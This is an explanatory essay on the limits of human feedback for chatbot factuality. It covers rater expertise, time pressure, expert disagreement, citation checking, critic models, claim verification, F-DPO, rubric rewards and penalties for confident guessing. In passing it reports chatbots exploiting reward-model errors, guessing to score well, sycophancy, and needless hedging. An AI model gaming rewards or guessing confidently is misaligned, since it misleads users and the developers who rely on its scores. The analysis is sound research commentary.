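Only about 3,300 of the customer requests used to train InstructGPT's reward model were questions to answer from general knowledge. Spread evenly over 500 subjects, that would be fewer than seven each. Real questions cluster around popular subjects, so many obscure subjects probably had none.

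The sample also depended on who OpenAI's customers were. Ouyang and colleagues explain that, for most of the project, OpenAI chose them from a waitlist that began with its own employees and their contacts. Over 96% of the data was in English. The researchers considered it too expensive to have people supervise a model on every task, so it mattered whether what the model learned in one field would carry over to others.

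### Lessons that carry over

The reward model's score is a weighted sum of numbers $h_j$ that describe the request and the answer:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_j w_j\, h_j(x,y)$$

The weights $w_j$ are the same for every request. Suppose $h_1$ is high whenever an answer stays on topic. If raters mark down recipes that wander off topic, training increases $w_1$, and the reward model also gives lower scores to off-topic answers about tax law, even if no rater saw one. A real network rarely has a single number with such a clear meaning, but the same principle applies to any quality that looks similar in every field, such as following the requested format.

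InstructGPT's behaviour fits this account. It wrote a story in French about a frog and answered a question about a list in a piece of code. GPT-3 had failed at both. Code and languages other than English made up a tiny part of InstructGPT's post-training data, and raters sometimes used a translation service to judge simple requests in languages they didn't speak.

But Ouyang and colleagues didn't measure how often this worked. They picked requests that illustrated the point, though they didn't pick among the answers. InstructGPT often replied in English to requests in other languages. Its habit of answering carried over to code, but its explanation of the code wasn't quite correct. It described the function as stepping through values of $n$ and $r$, which are both fixed inputs, and only someone who reads code would notice the mistake.

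Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the reward model could predict the votes of new raters. They divided the raters into five groups and trained on four at a time. The reward models predicted 72.4% of the votes of raters they had learned from and 69.6% of the votes of the group left out. The drop is small, but the new raters judged the same kinds of request, so the test doesn't show how well the models would predict votes in a new subject.

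Another comparison suggests that variety matters more than quantity. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3, each on about a million examples from a public collection (FLAN or T0) of standard language tasks such as classification and question answering. Raters preferred InstructGPT to these models 78% and 79% of the time. Both also did worse than the model fine-tuned on only about 13,000 example answers of the kind customers wanted, because extensive training on tasks like classification had not prepared them for open-ended writing.

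A model may fail to learn even something raters could easily teach if too few training examples cover it. InstructGPT accepted the premise that people should eat socks after meditating, which any rater would have known was absurd. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened because few training requests contained a false premise.

### Facts don't carry over, but caution might

Suppose a doctor rejects an answer that gives ten times the correct dose of a drug. The reward model may learn to score that claim lower, but the vote contains no information about the right dose of any other drug. A rater who discovers that a novel about beekeepers doesn't exist hasn't learned whether a novel about lighthouse keepers does. Wrong doses and invented titles have the same form as correct ones, so the reward model can't use form alone to recognise other errors of these kinds.

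If raters consistently looked up titles in the subjects they knew, the reward model could learn a more general rule of giving low scores to titles it doesn't recognise. That rule would also apply in fields where nobody had checked anything. It would work only as well as the reward model can tell familiar titles from unfamiliar ones, and it would also penalise real but obscure novels.

Ratings can therefore influence what a chatbot does across many fields when it lacks a fact, but they can't supply the fact. They can also teach it to be cautious when it doesn't need to be, as InstructGPT's hedging about the pumpkin showed. For caution to carry over usefully to other fields, raters have to reward it when the model lacks the knowledge and penalize it when the model has the knowledge, which they can't do reliably in a field they don't know.

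### An instruction not to skip

InstructGPT's raters generally had to skip comparisons they lacked the expertise to judge. Raters who evaluated Google's Gemini chatbot for the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic could do the same until December 2024. Then, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which summarised a TechCrunch report on internal guidance, they received a new instruction: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." They were to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked knowledge of the area. They could still skip tasks that were missing much of the information or contained harmful material that required a special consent form.

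One contractor objected that the purpose of skipping had been to pass the task to someone better qualified. An invented example shows what is at stake. One answer about a medicine gives the wrong dose in a neat list, and another gives the right dose in a plain paragraph. One rater in ten knows the dose and always votes for the correct answer. Of the other nine tenths, 70% prefer the neat list. If everyone votes, the wrong answer wins

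$$0.9 \times 0.7 = 63\%$$

of the comparisons. If those who don't know the dose skip the task, the developer gets a tenth as many votes, but all of them favour the right dose.

The instruction would do less harm if the developer separated judgements of style from judgements of accuracy, and the contractors' notes would help with that. Skipping, though, may leave the developer with no ratings in fields that few raters know.

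Google told Engadget that raters give feedback on style and format as well as content, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but in aggregate help measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the new wording shouldn't necessarily change Gemini's accuracy, since raters judge only what they understand. If so, the wording isn't evidence that Google trained Gemini on uninformed ratings. But measurements can affect a product indirectly, as when good results in tests and user trials helped persuade OpenAI to release the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

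Google also pointed to its new benchmark, FACTS Grounding, which covers closed-domain tasks by checking an answer's accuracy against text supplied with the request. It can't establish whether a dose that Gemini gives from memory is correct.

### Fifteen minutes to check an answer

A September 2025 Guardian article by Varsha Bansal drew on interviews with ten current and former GlobalLogic workers. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, whom it quotes, reposted it in full in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). GlobalLogic divided its staff into generalist raters and better-paid "super raters", some of whom worked in small groups with specialist knowledge. Many of the early recruits were teachers, and others were writers or had doctorates in physics.

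Checking facts was part of the job. One worker compared two answers to each request and rated whether they were true and cited accurate sources. Another said her time limit for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15 after about six months, although she still had to read, check and rate answers of around 500 words each.

Cutting the time limit from 30 minutes to 15 probably reduced checking by more than half, because reading the answers takes as long as before. At 250 words a minute, a rater needs four minutes to read two 500-word answers. If each search takes two minutes, the rater has time for 13 searches under the 30-minute limit and five under the 15-minute limit. Five searches are enough to check one list of five novels, but the rater has two lists to compare.

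Other workers described tasks they weren't qualified to do. Rebecca Jackson-Artis, a writer, had to enter details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer. She said she imagined someone newly diagnosed searching for what she was editing. Her supervisor had told her to "just get the numbers done". A super rater received one question on astrophysics and another on mathematics. He knew nothing about either, but said he still had to check their accuracy. His account is hard to reconcile with Google's explanation that raters judge only the parts they understand.

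When two raters disagreed, GlobalLogic held meetings to reach a consensus. One worker said the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing their answers. Casilli told the newspaper that people with more cultural capital or motivation may sway such a group. The recorded ratings will then agree, even if only the rater who gave way knew the subject.

Bloomberg had published similar complaints earlier. In a passage in OSnews' *Google's AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they're overworked*, six contract workers said they had to assess answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws without specific expertise, and documents showed time limits as short as three minutes. These accounts come from a few workers, many of them anonymous, and nobody measured how many false answers they approved. Google repeated to the Guardian that raters' scores don't directly affect its models.

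A controlled experiment provides better evidence that people miss wrong answers, though its participants weren't paid raters at an AI company. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Lexin Zhou, Wout Schellaert and colleagues gave models questions of varying difficulty, including sums, anagrams, geography and science, and asked people to judge the answers. Earlier models had often avoided hard questions. Larger models with more post-training much more often gave plausible wrong answers instead, and people frequently overlooked these errors on difficult questions. The researchers found no range of easy questions in which the models made no mistakes or people reliably caught them.

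The models in that study are now old, and newer ones get far more of such questions right. The second result still gives developers reason to doubt that raters will avoid mistakes by sticking to easy material. Raters may not look up the answer when a question seems easy, as with the request for novels about beekeepers.

### Hiring people who know the field

The obvious remedy is to recruit raters with the missing knowledge. In April 2026 Business Insider reported on Project Stagecraft, which the start-up Handshake AI runs for OpenAI. According to Digital Today, the project employs about 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers in occupations ranging from raising livestock to composing music and flying airliners. Each freelancer invents a worker in their own industry and writes a request as if asking a colleague for a real piece of work, including the background, the goal, any reference material and the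 finished product they expect. Bureaucrats India's *OpenAI turns to everyday office work to sharpen next AI models* relays a Wired report that OpenAI and Handshake also collect examples of work that contractors did in their actual jobs.

These projects address the coverage problem by adding requests that a general rater would never think of and couldn't judge. One professional who trains AI told CBS News that he and others were teaching it to think like a human expert so that it wouldn't present things as facts when they aren't.

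Knowing a field doesn't always help a rater check an answer's facts, though. A professional beekeeper could tell whether the plots in answer B get the bees right, but would be no better than anyone else at telling which of the novels exist. A librarian who has never kept bees would do much better, because librarians know where to search and when to stop looking. A list of occupations also covers people's work more thoroughly than their private interests, which prompt many requests for novels.

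Experts also need time to check claims. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a communications specialist on a contract for a leading AI company. The client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and she wasn't paid for tasks that took longer. An expert may recognise a suspicious claim faster than a general rater, but checking it can take just as long.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

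Experts may also disagree with one another. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues tested this in mental health, where a bad answer can do serious harm. They wrote requests from imaginary users, varying how severe the symptoms were and how directly the user described them. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 requests.

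Three certified psychiatrists rated the answers without knowing which model had written them. They first spent 90 minutes together going over the scales and practising on other answers. Each then independently scored all 360 answers from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as relevance, empathy and correctness, by which the researchers meant conformity with clinical evidence. Afterwards, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes.

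The main measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between the answers:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{V_{\text{answers}}}{V_{\text{answers}} + V_{\text{raters}} + V_{\text{leftover}}}$$

Here $V_{\text{raters}}$ is the variation that comes from some psychiatrists being stricter than others, and $V_{\text{leftover}}$ is the remaining variation. Under a common guideline, a value below 0.40 is poor and one of at least 0.75 is excellent.

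| Quality | One psychiatrist's scores | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 |
| Practical help and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |

Across all the qualities, the value for one psychiatrist was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation in scores reflected differences between the answers. The psychiatrists' scores differed more on answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts than on answers to people with attention disorders. The gap was statistically significant but only 0.14 points on the 5-point scale. Jafari and colleagues' summary says the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, but their detailed results show slightly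 more disagreement about answers that risked reinforcing a patient's hallucinations.

The low value for relevance is consistent with the finding that raters easily notice off-topic answers, because the intraclass correlation depends on how much the answers differ. If nearly all of them stay on the subject, as current models' answers usually do, small differences in raters' strictness will account for most of the variation. Hosking's participants had to spot an answer to a completely different request, which is much easier than ranking several relevant ones. Similarity among the answers may have lowered the other values too, so they don't show that psychiatrists would disagree about a plainly dangerous answer.

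### Disagreements about practice and errors of fact

In interviews, the psychiatrists described different priorities, which explain much of their disagreement. The first cared most about whether an answer could hurt someone, and gave the highest average score, 4.19. The second cared whether an answer would encourage the person to seek help, and gave an average of 3.76. The third paid most attention to the user's culture and circumstances, and gave an average of 3.64.

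The psychiatrists differed most over whether an answer made its limits clear. The third psychiatrist gave a high score only if the answer reminded the user that it came from an AI and not from a professional. Few did, so this psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2. The first psychiatrist was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The third psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that the first gave a 4.

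Neither of them had misread the answers. If the researchers had asked whether each answer stated that it came from an AI, the two would probably have agreed almost every time. They disagreed about whether an answer needed to state this, which is a question about good practice that no search could settle. The second psychiatrist said, "There's no blood test for a good response." For questions about a novel, a library catalogue comes much closer to providing such a test.

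Averaging more raters' scores has different effects on these two kinds of disagreement. For practice, the standard formula for the reliability of an average of $k$ raters is

$$\text{ICC}_k = \frac{k \cdot \text{ICC}}{1 + (k-1) \cdot \text{ICC}}$$

At the overall reliability of 0.269, averaging the ratings of nine psychiatrists would be enough to reach 0.75. Ratings of boundaries and disclaimers would take 32 psychiatrists. But Jafari and colleagues point out that an average of incompatible standards may match no psychiatrist's judgement. Adding raters would make the average more stable, but would not make it a standard that anyone would defend.

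A question of fact has a right answer for the majority to find. If three experts each identify a wrong dose 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. Majority voting fails if the experts share a misconception or if none of them checks, but the developer can then look up the dose.

The correctness scores mix the two kinds of disagreement. Conformity with clinical evidence is partly a matter of fact, yet the psychiatrists agreed on it only slightly more than on how much harm an answer might do. They may have missed factual errors, weighed the same evidence differently or found few errors to disagree about. The study didn't independently check the facts, so it can't show which of these happened or how often an expert approves a false statement.

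Jafari and colleagues doubt that longer discussion would help, because it might only pressure the experts to conform. They recommend that developers measure agreement separately for each quality before averaging the scores, and ask experts to declare their approach before they start. A developer could also decide that every answer about suicide must state that it comes from an AI, and tell raters to enforce that rule. This policy would raise agreement, and it would be more open than settling the question by averaging scores.

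The study had only three psychiatrists and no general raters for comparison, so it isn't a reason to prefer untrained raters. An answer about depression might recommend the wrong dose of a drug and fail to remind the user that they are talking to an AI. A psychiatrist is much more likely than a general rater to notice the dose, and two psychiatrists who both notice it should agree that it is wrong. They could still score the answer differently because of the missing reminder. A developer who sees only the overall scores can't tell whether they differ because one psychiatrist missed the dose or because only one wanted the reminder.

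## Giving raters better checks, and rewarding accuracy directly

Even an expert has to notice the error, and the expert's vote doesn't show which fault decided it. Some remedies keep the vote but make errors easier to find. Others correct the vote afterwards or replace it with a score that depends on whether the answer is true.

### Answers that come with their sources

The smallest change is to have the chatbot cite sources for its claims, so that a rater can open a page instead of searching for one. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) were early research systems that answered questions from retrieved text and showed the evidence. The two invented novels in a list like answer B have no publisher's page, so the chatbot would have to leave them without links or link to pages that don't mention them. A rater who checks the links would notice either problem within seconds.

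This only helps if the links support the claims. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, put 1,450 queries to each of four commercial systems built along these lines: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. Thirty-four people judged the answers against the cited pages, using two measures:

$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{statements their citations fully support}}{\text{statements about the world}}$$

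$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{\text{citations that support their statement}}{\text{all citations}}$$

On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). A sentence with one unsupported detail counted as unsupported, so the recall figure doesn't mean that nearly half of the sentences were false. One answer said that the James Webb Space Telescope had captured the first direct image of an exoplanet, but the NASA page it cited was about Webb confirming its first exoplanet.

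The same people rated how helpful each answer seemed, and these ratings had a correlation of −0.96 with citation precision. Liu and colleagues suspect that some systems copied closely from the pages they cited, so their citations fitted well but the copied text often had little to do with the question. A correlation this strong is presumably between the averages of the four systems, and four points are too few to establish a general rule. Still, if developers add links but keep asking raters which answer is more helpful, raters who don't open the links may pick the one with worse citations.

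These systems date from early 2023, but newer models with search still cite real papers for claims the papers don't support. A source can also be wrong. A chatbot that recommended *Tidewater Dreams* could have cited the *Chicago Sun-Times* reading list, a real page that fully supported the false claim.

### Criticism written by another model

Links still leave the rater to do the reading, but a second model can read the answer first and point out possible faults. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained such a model, CriticGPT, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). It receives a question and an answer, usually code, and comments on passages it quotes from the answer.

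Training a critic poses the same problem as training a chatbot, because raters have to decide whether a criticism is right. To make this easier, the researchers had contractors insert bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, describe each bug, and check that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing which bugs a good critique should find. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train the critic through reinforcement learning. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse on automated tests. The researchers suspect that, without knowing where the bugs were, raters agreed too little for the reward model to learn much from their rankings.

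For comparison, contractors with a median of five years' Python experience wrote their own reviews. They could run the code and typically took about 50 minutes. On errors that ChatGPT made naturally, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' 63% of the time, and CriticGPT also caught more of the planted bugs. The contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and some of them didn't know the Python libraries involved.

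In another experiment, which went beyond code, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". Whenever it reported a problem, a contractor reread the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers as severely. The comparison somewhat exaggerates CriticGPT's advantage, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, while the 6% seems to cover "flawless" answers in general. Nobody independently verified the faults either, so a persuasive false criticism could have counted as a success.

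Critic models invent faults much more often than people do. Longer critiques catch more bugs but also contain more imaginary ones. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments deleted some of the invented faults, and their finished critiques contained fewer than the critic's but more than those of contractors working alone. McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance between catching bugs and inventing them would produce the best chatbot, because testing each balance would have required a separate round of ratings and training, which was too expensive. For the same reason, they didn't test whether critic-assisted ratings lead to a better chatbot at all. They warn that a critic can also add consistent biases, which don't average out over many raters.

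A critic would probably help less with novels than with code, because a contractor can run code to check whether a reported bug is real. CriticGPT also started from the same trained network as the ChatGPT version in the study, so there is no reason to think it was more accurate about minor novels. It might have flagged real but obscure titles as well as invented ones. The paper notes that models have corrected themselves more successfully when they had extra information, which for titles would mean a catalogue search. The planting method should work well for titles too, since a developer could slip invented ones into lists of real books and know exactly what the critic should find.

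### Checking an answer claim by claim

A program can also do the searching. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which FActScore, SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) and VeriScore mostly share. A language model splits an answer into small separate claims, software retrieves documents or web pages for each one, and a language model decides whether those sources support the claim. For an entry in the beekeeper list, the claims might be that the novel exists, that the named author wrote it, and that it is about a beekeeper.

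Splitting answers into claims works fairly well. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers compared 410 claims with the 15 answers they came from. All but one matched what the answer had stated, and the model had missed only three claims. Another 13 made no sense on their own. "She wrote it in 1998", for example, is useless as a search query without the names of the author and the book. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) cautions that nothing guarantees a good split. Its three expert annotators agreed in 74% to 93% of cases, depending on which quality of the split they were judging.

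Where a checker searches also matters. To save money, *FactAlign* (2024) used SAFE's procedure with Wikipedia in place of Google. Its counts of supported claims in each answer correlated at 0.93 with SAFE's, but its counts of unsupported claims correlated at only 0.82. The two checkers therefore agreed less about the errors, which developers most want to find. Many minor novels have no Wikipedia article, so a checker that searches only Wikipedia would struggle to tell them from invented ones.

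A developer can turn the results into a reward. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares its own method with two such rewards, one graded and one all-or-nothing. If the checker looks only at whether the titles exist, a simple graded reward gives answer B three fifths of the marks, and an all-or-nothing reward gives it none. Both give full marks to answer C, but also to a list with a single real novel. To prevent such short answers, the graded method also rewards detail and relevance, which brings back some of the pressure to list five books whether or not the model can name five real ones.

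The amount of checking is another obstacle. If a developer trains on 20,000 requests, samples 16 answers to each and finds 15 claims per answer, the checker has to verify 4.8 million claims. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* describes the existing checkers as too slow to score answers during reinforcement learning. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids live searches with a checklist of facts prepared beforehand and a reward model for truthfulness, both based on what the base model can already state correctly. The paper acknowledges that this substitute differs from the search-based test used at the end. The chatbot can therefore learn to exploit the substitute's mistakes, as it can with any reward model.

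*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* checks claims against a supplied text if there is one and against search results otherwise. The researchers also tried supervising the reasoning the model writes before its answer, but this didn't significantly improve long answers.

### Relabelling the votes

Developers already have large collections of votes, some of which favour a false answer. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, correct these votes with F-DPO, a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each answer is labelled as either factual or containing a hallucination. When raters preferred an answer with a hallucination to a factual one, F-DPO reverses their order. All other pairs keep the raters' order.

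After the swap, the loss for a pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m - \lambda\,\Delta h)\big)$$

where $m$ measures how far training has moved the chatbot towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. The difference $\Delta h$ is 1 if only the chosen answer is factual, and 0 if both answers have the same label. With $\Delta h = 0$ this is ordinary DPO.

The main experiments used λ = 100. In ordinary DPO, the push on a pair weakens as the chatbot comes to favour the chosen answer, falling to about 5% of its maximum when $\beta m$ reaches 3. In F-DPO with β = 0.1, the push on a pair that differs in truth is still above 99% of its maximum at that point.

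For the beekeeper request, F-DPO would choose C over B regardless of how the raters voted, as long as the labels were correct. Between A and C, which are both factual, it would keep the raters' choice. That seems sensible, because whether an irrelevant whaling novel is worse than two missing books is a matter of preference.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, produced the labels by judging the answers in a collection of about 80,000 comparisons. Chaduvula and colleagues added false versions of true answers, much as McAleese's contractors had planted bugs, and balanced the mixture, which left 45,000 pairs. They then trained seven open models. The table gives the share of each model's answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

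| Model | Before this training | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO made five of the seven models less factual. This result may exaggerate the harm done by ordinary votes, because balancing the data by factual label could have increased the share of false winners. F-DPO beat ordinary DPO on every model. According to the paper's abstract, it also consistently improved on the base models, but Gemma-2-2B ended up worse than it started.

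Most of the gain seems to come from pushing harder on pairs whose answers differ in truth. On Qwen3-8B, the rate was 30.2% with ordinary DPO, 28.0% with the mislabelled pairs swapped, 15.0% with the stronger push alone, and 8.4% with both changes.

The main weakness is that GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results. If it mistakes an invented novel for a real one, the novel counts as factual in both training and testing. The researchers compared its grades with human judgements on a sample and found a correlation of 0.8, which is good but doesn't rule out the same errors in labelling and grading. TruthfulQA, the test of popular falsehoods, is a more independent check. On one of its multiple-choice measures, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy rose from 50.0% to 58.5% with F-DPO and fell to 47.2% with ordinary DPO. But a model can get better at avoiding popular falsehoods without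 getting better at obscure titles.

The labels also don't record how many errors an answer contains. A list with one invented novel and a list with five both get a 1, so F-DPO follows the raters' choice between them, even if the raters preferred the list with five.

### Scoring against written criteria

A rubric can separate faults that a single label or vote combines. HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), each criterion is worth a positive or negative number of points, and a reviewer or a model records whether the answer met it. A developer could use such a rubric to tell whether an answer about depression lost points for a wrong dose or for a missing reminder that it came from an AI.

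Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a model. If criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$, and $c_j$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

In another version, which did best overall, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10. The researchers used this version to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 3,500 HealthBench requests, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tested the trained model on 1,000 other conversations.

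| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge gives a mark without rubric or model answer | 23.9% |
| Judge compares the answer with a model answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a language model wrote without a model answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a language model wrote from a model answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a model answer to compare with added 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2. So having correct information seems to have helped the judge more than having it as a list. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method was significantly better than comparison with a model answer, but the difference was 0.3 points. They also tried a fixed list of general criteria, such as whether the response "contains correct information", and this did worse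 than rubrics written for each question. Such a criterion doesn't help a judge who can't tell whether, for example, a dose is correct.

The same difficulty arises with the novels, and the weights create another. Suppose the rubric for the beekeeper request has four criteria and uses Gunjal and colleagues' weights for essential, important and optional criteria and for pitfalls.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
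|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists five novels | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Every book listed is about beekeepers | 0.7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gives author and plot | 0.3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids invented titles | 0.9 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

A judge who doesn't look up the titles gives B a perfect 1.0. B still beats C if the judge catches both invented novels, because listing five books is worth slightly more than avoiding invented ones. C wins only if the developer gives more weight to avoiding invented books than to listing five. A rubric at least shows how the developer weighted the two, whereas in a preference vote each rater decides.

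*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) surveys later methods. One of them, QuRL, builds the rubric for each question from web pages, which gives the judge outside information. Other researchers combine rubrics for open-ended questions with automatic checks for questions that have a definite answer, and report better results than with either alone.

### Credit for "I don't know"

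C loses under that rubric partly because an admission of ignorance earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is how most tests of language models work, and that it encourages models to guess. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of guessing an answer correctly. A right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. On average, a guess is worth

$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0 = 0.3$$

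so guessing beats abstaining. If each wrong answer costs a point, a guess is worth

$$0.3 \times 1 - 0.7 \times 1 = -0.4$$

and the model does better to abstain. Kalai and colleagues propose that test questions should state a confidence threshold $t$ and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for an error. A model that is right with probability $p$ then gains by answering if

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

which is true exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. A penalty of one point corresponds to a threshold of 50%, and a penalty of nine points to 90%.

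"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine scored answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a rubric under which "I don't know" might still score lower than an answer with invented content.

OpenAI's summary of the paper uses results from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, to show how much the scoring rule can matter. The last two rows of the table show those results scored under the two rules.

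| Per 100 SimpleQA questions | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52 | 1 |
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| Points with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Points with one lost per error | −4 | −51 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the older o4-mini scores two percentage points higher than GPT-5-thinking-mini, though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of just 0.05 points per wrong answer would put GPT-5-thinking-mini ahead.

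The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish that benchmarks make chatbots guess. For that, developers would have to train towards these scores, or choose between models by them, enough to affect the chatbot's behaviour. Kalai and colleagues themselves write that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. OpenAI also released GPT-5-thinking-mini despite its slightly lower accuracy, so a developer can evidently accept a small loss on this kind of score. The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), again partly blames accuracy scores.

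The paper acknowledges other limits. Its examples are questions about a single fact, whereas a biography can contain one error or many. It treats all errors as equally bad, although the ideal penalty would depend on how much a mistake harms the particular user. Its three categories also leave out hedging, asking the user a question, and omitting a doubtful detail.

A penalty also works only if the model's confidence matches how often it is right. If an error loses one point, a model that is 80% sure a title is real will still include it, even if the true chance is only 30%. This is a realistic risk, because post-training made GPT-4's probabilities less reliable on multiple-choice questions.

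A further objection is that the grader has to notice the error. Suppose the grader catches a share $d$ of wrong answers and gives the rest full marks. With a one-point penalty, the 30% guess is worth

$$0.3 + 0.7\,\big[(1-d) - d\big] = 1 - 1.4\,d$$

which is positive unless the grader catches more than about 71% of the errors. Raters who don't search will catch far fewer invented novels than that, and so guessing would still pay. Kalai and colleagues mention a similar risk in benchmarks that use language models as graders, which sometimes mark a wrong guess as correct.

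Developers can also use such a penalty in training, without waiting for the benchmarks to change. *TruthRL* (2025) rewards a right answer with 1, an expression of uncertainty with 0 and a wrong answer with −1. Its algorithm samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If one of four answers is right, two are wrong and one is "I don't know", the average is −0.25, so the algorithm reinforces both the right answer and "I don't know".

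| Answer | Right-or-wrong reward | Minus the average | *TruthRL* reward | Minus the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | +0.75 | 1 | +1.25 |
| Wrong (two answers) | 0 | −0.25 | −1 | −0.75 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |

Right-or-wrong scoring discourages "I don't know" as strongly as it discourages a false answer. The three-way reward encourages "I don't know" in this case, though less than it encourages the right answer. As training went on, the model abstained more often on one group of questions and less often on another, so the reward didn't simply teach it to refuse.

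The all-or-nothing reward for longer answers discourages guesses even more strongly. Answer C would earn 1, but adding a fourth title with a 30% chance of being real would lower the expected reward to 0.3, because a single invented novel makes the reward 0. A model trained this way might leave out a title that is 90% likely to be real, even though many readers would prefer to see it, particularly if the answer marked it as uncertain.

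### Error rates in 2026

Recent models still make many factual errors. The website Live in the Future lists hallucination rates for three 2026 models on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge: 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The rate seems to be the share of wrong answers among questions a model didn't answer correctly, because GPT-5.5 also answered 57% of all questions correctly, and 57% and 86% add up to more than 100%. If so, GPT-5.5 was wrong on about 37% of all questions and declined to answer about 6%.

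These are second-hand figures from a single site, and the questions are probably much harder than most of what users ask. Still, the figures suggest that a more capable model isn't necessarily more likely to decline to answer, since GPT-5.5 scored highest of the three on a general index of ability. The rates for invented references show a similar split between models that decline and models that guess.

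For *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models about his own life and marked the errors himself, hardly needing to look anything up. He then tested whether language models could do the marking, and the best reached an F1 score of 0.93 on errors he had already identified. (F1 combines the share of real errors found with the share of reported errors that are real, and 1 is perfect.) This result is encouraging for automated graders, but the test covers one man's biography, and finding a known error is easier than establishing that an obscure novel doesn't exist.

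None of these results can be credited to a particular remedy. Developers change the pretraining text, the size of the model, the post-training data and the rewards from one release to the next, and they rarely publish enough to separate the effects. Even the difference between o4-mini and GPT-5-thinking-mini, which come from the same company and were scored on the same test, could be due to a reward for abstaining, better example answers or a different base model. Studies such as the F-DPO experiments isolate a single change by training copies of the same model with and without it, but only with models of up to 14 billion parameters.
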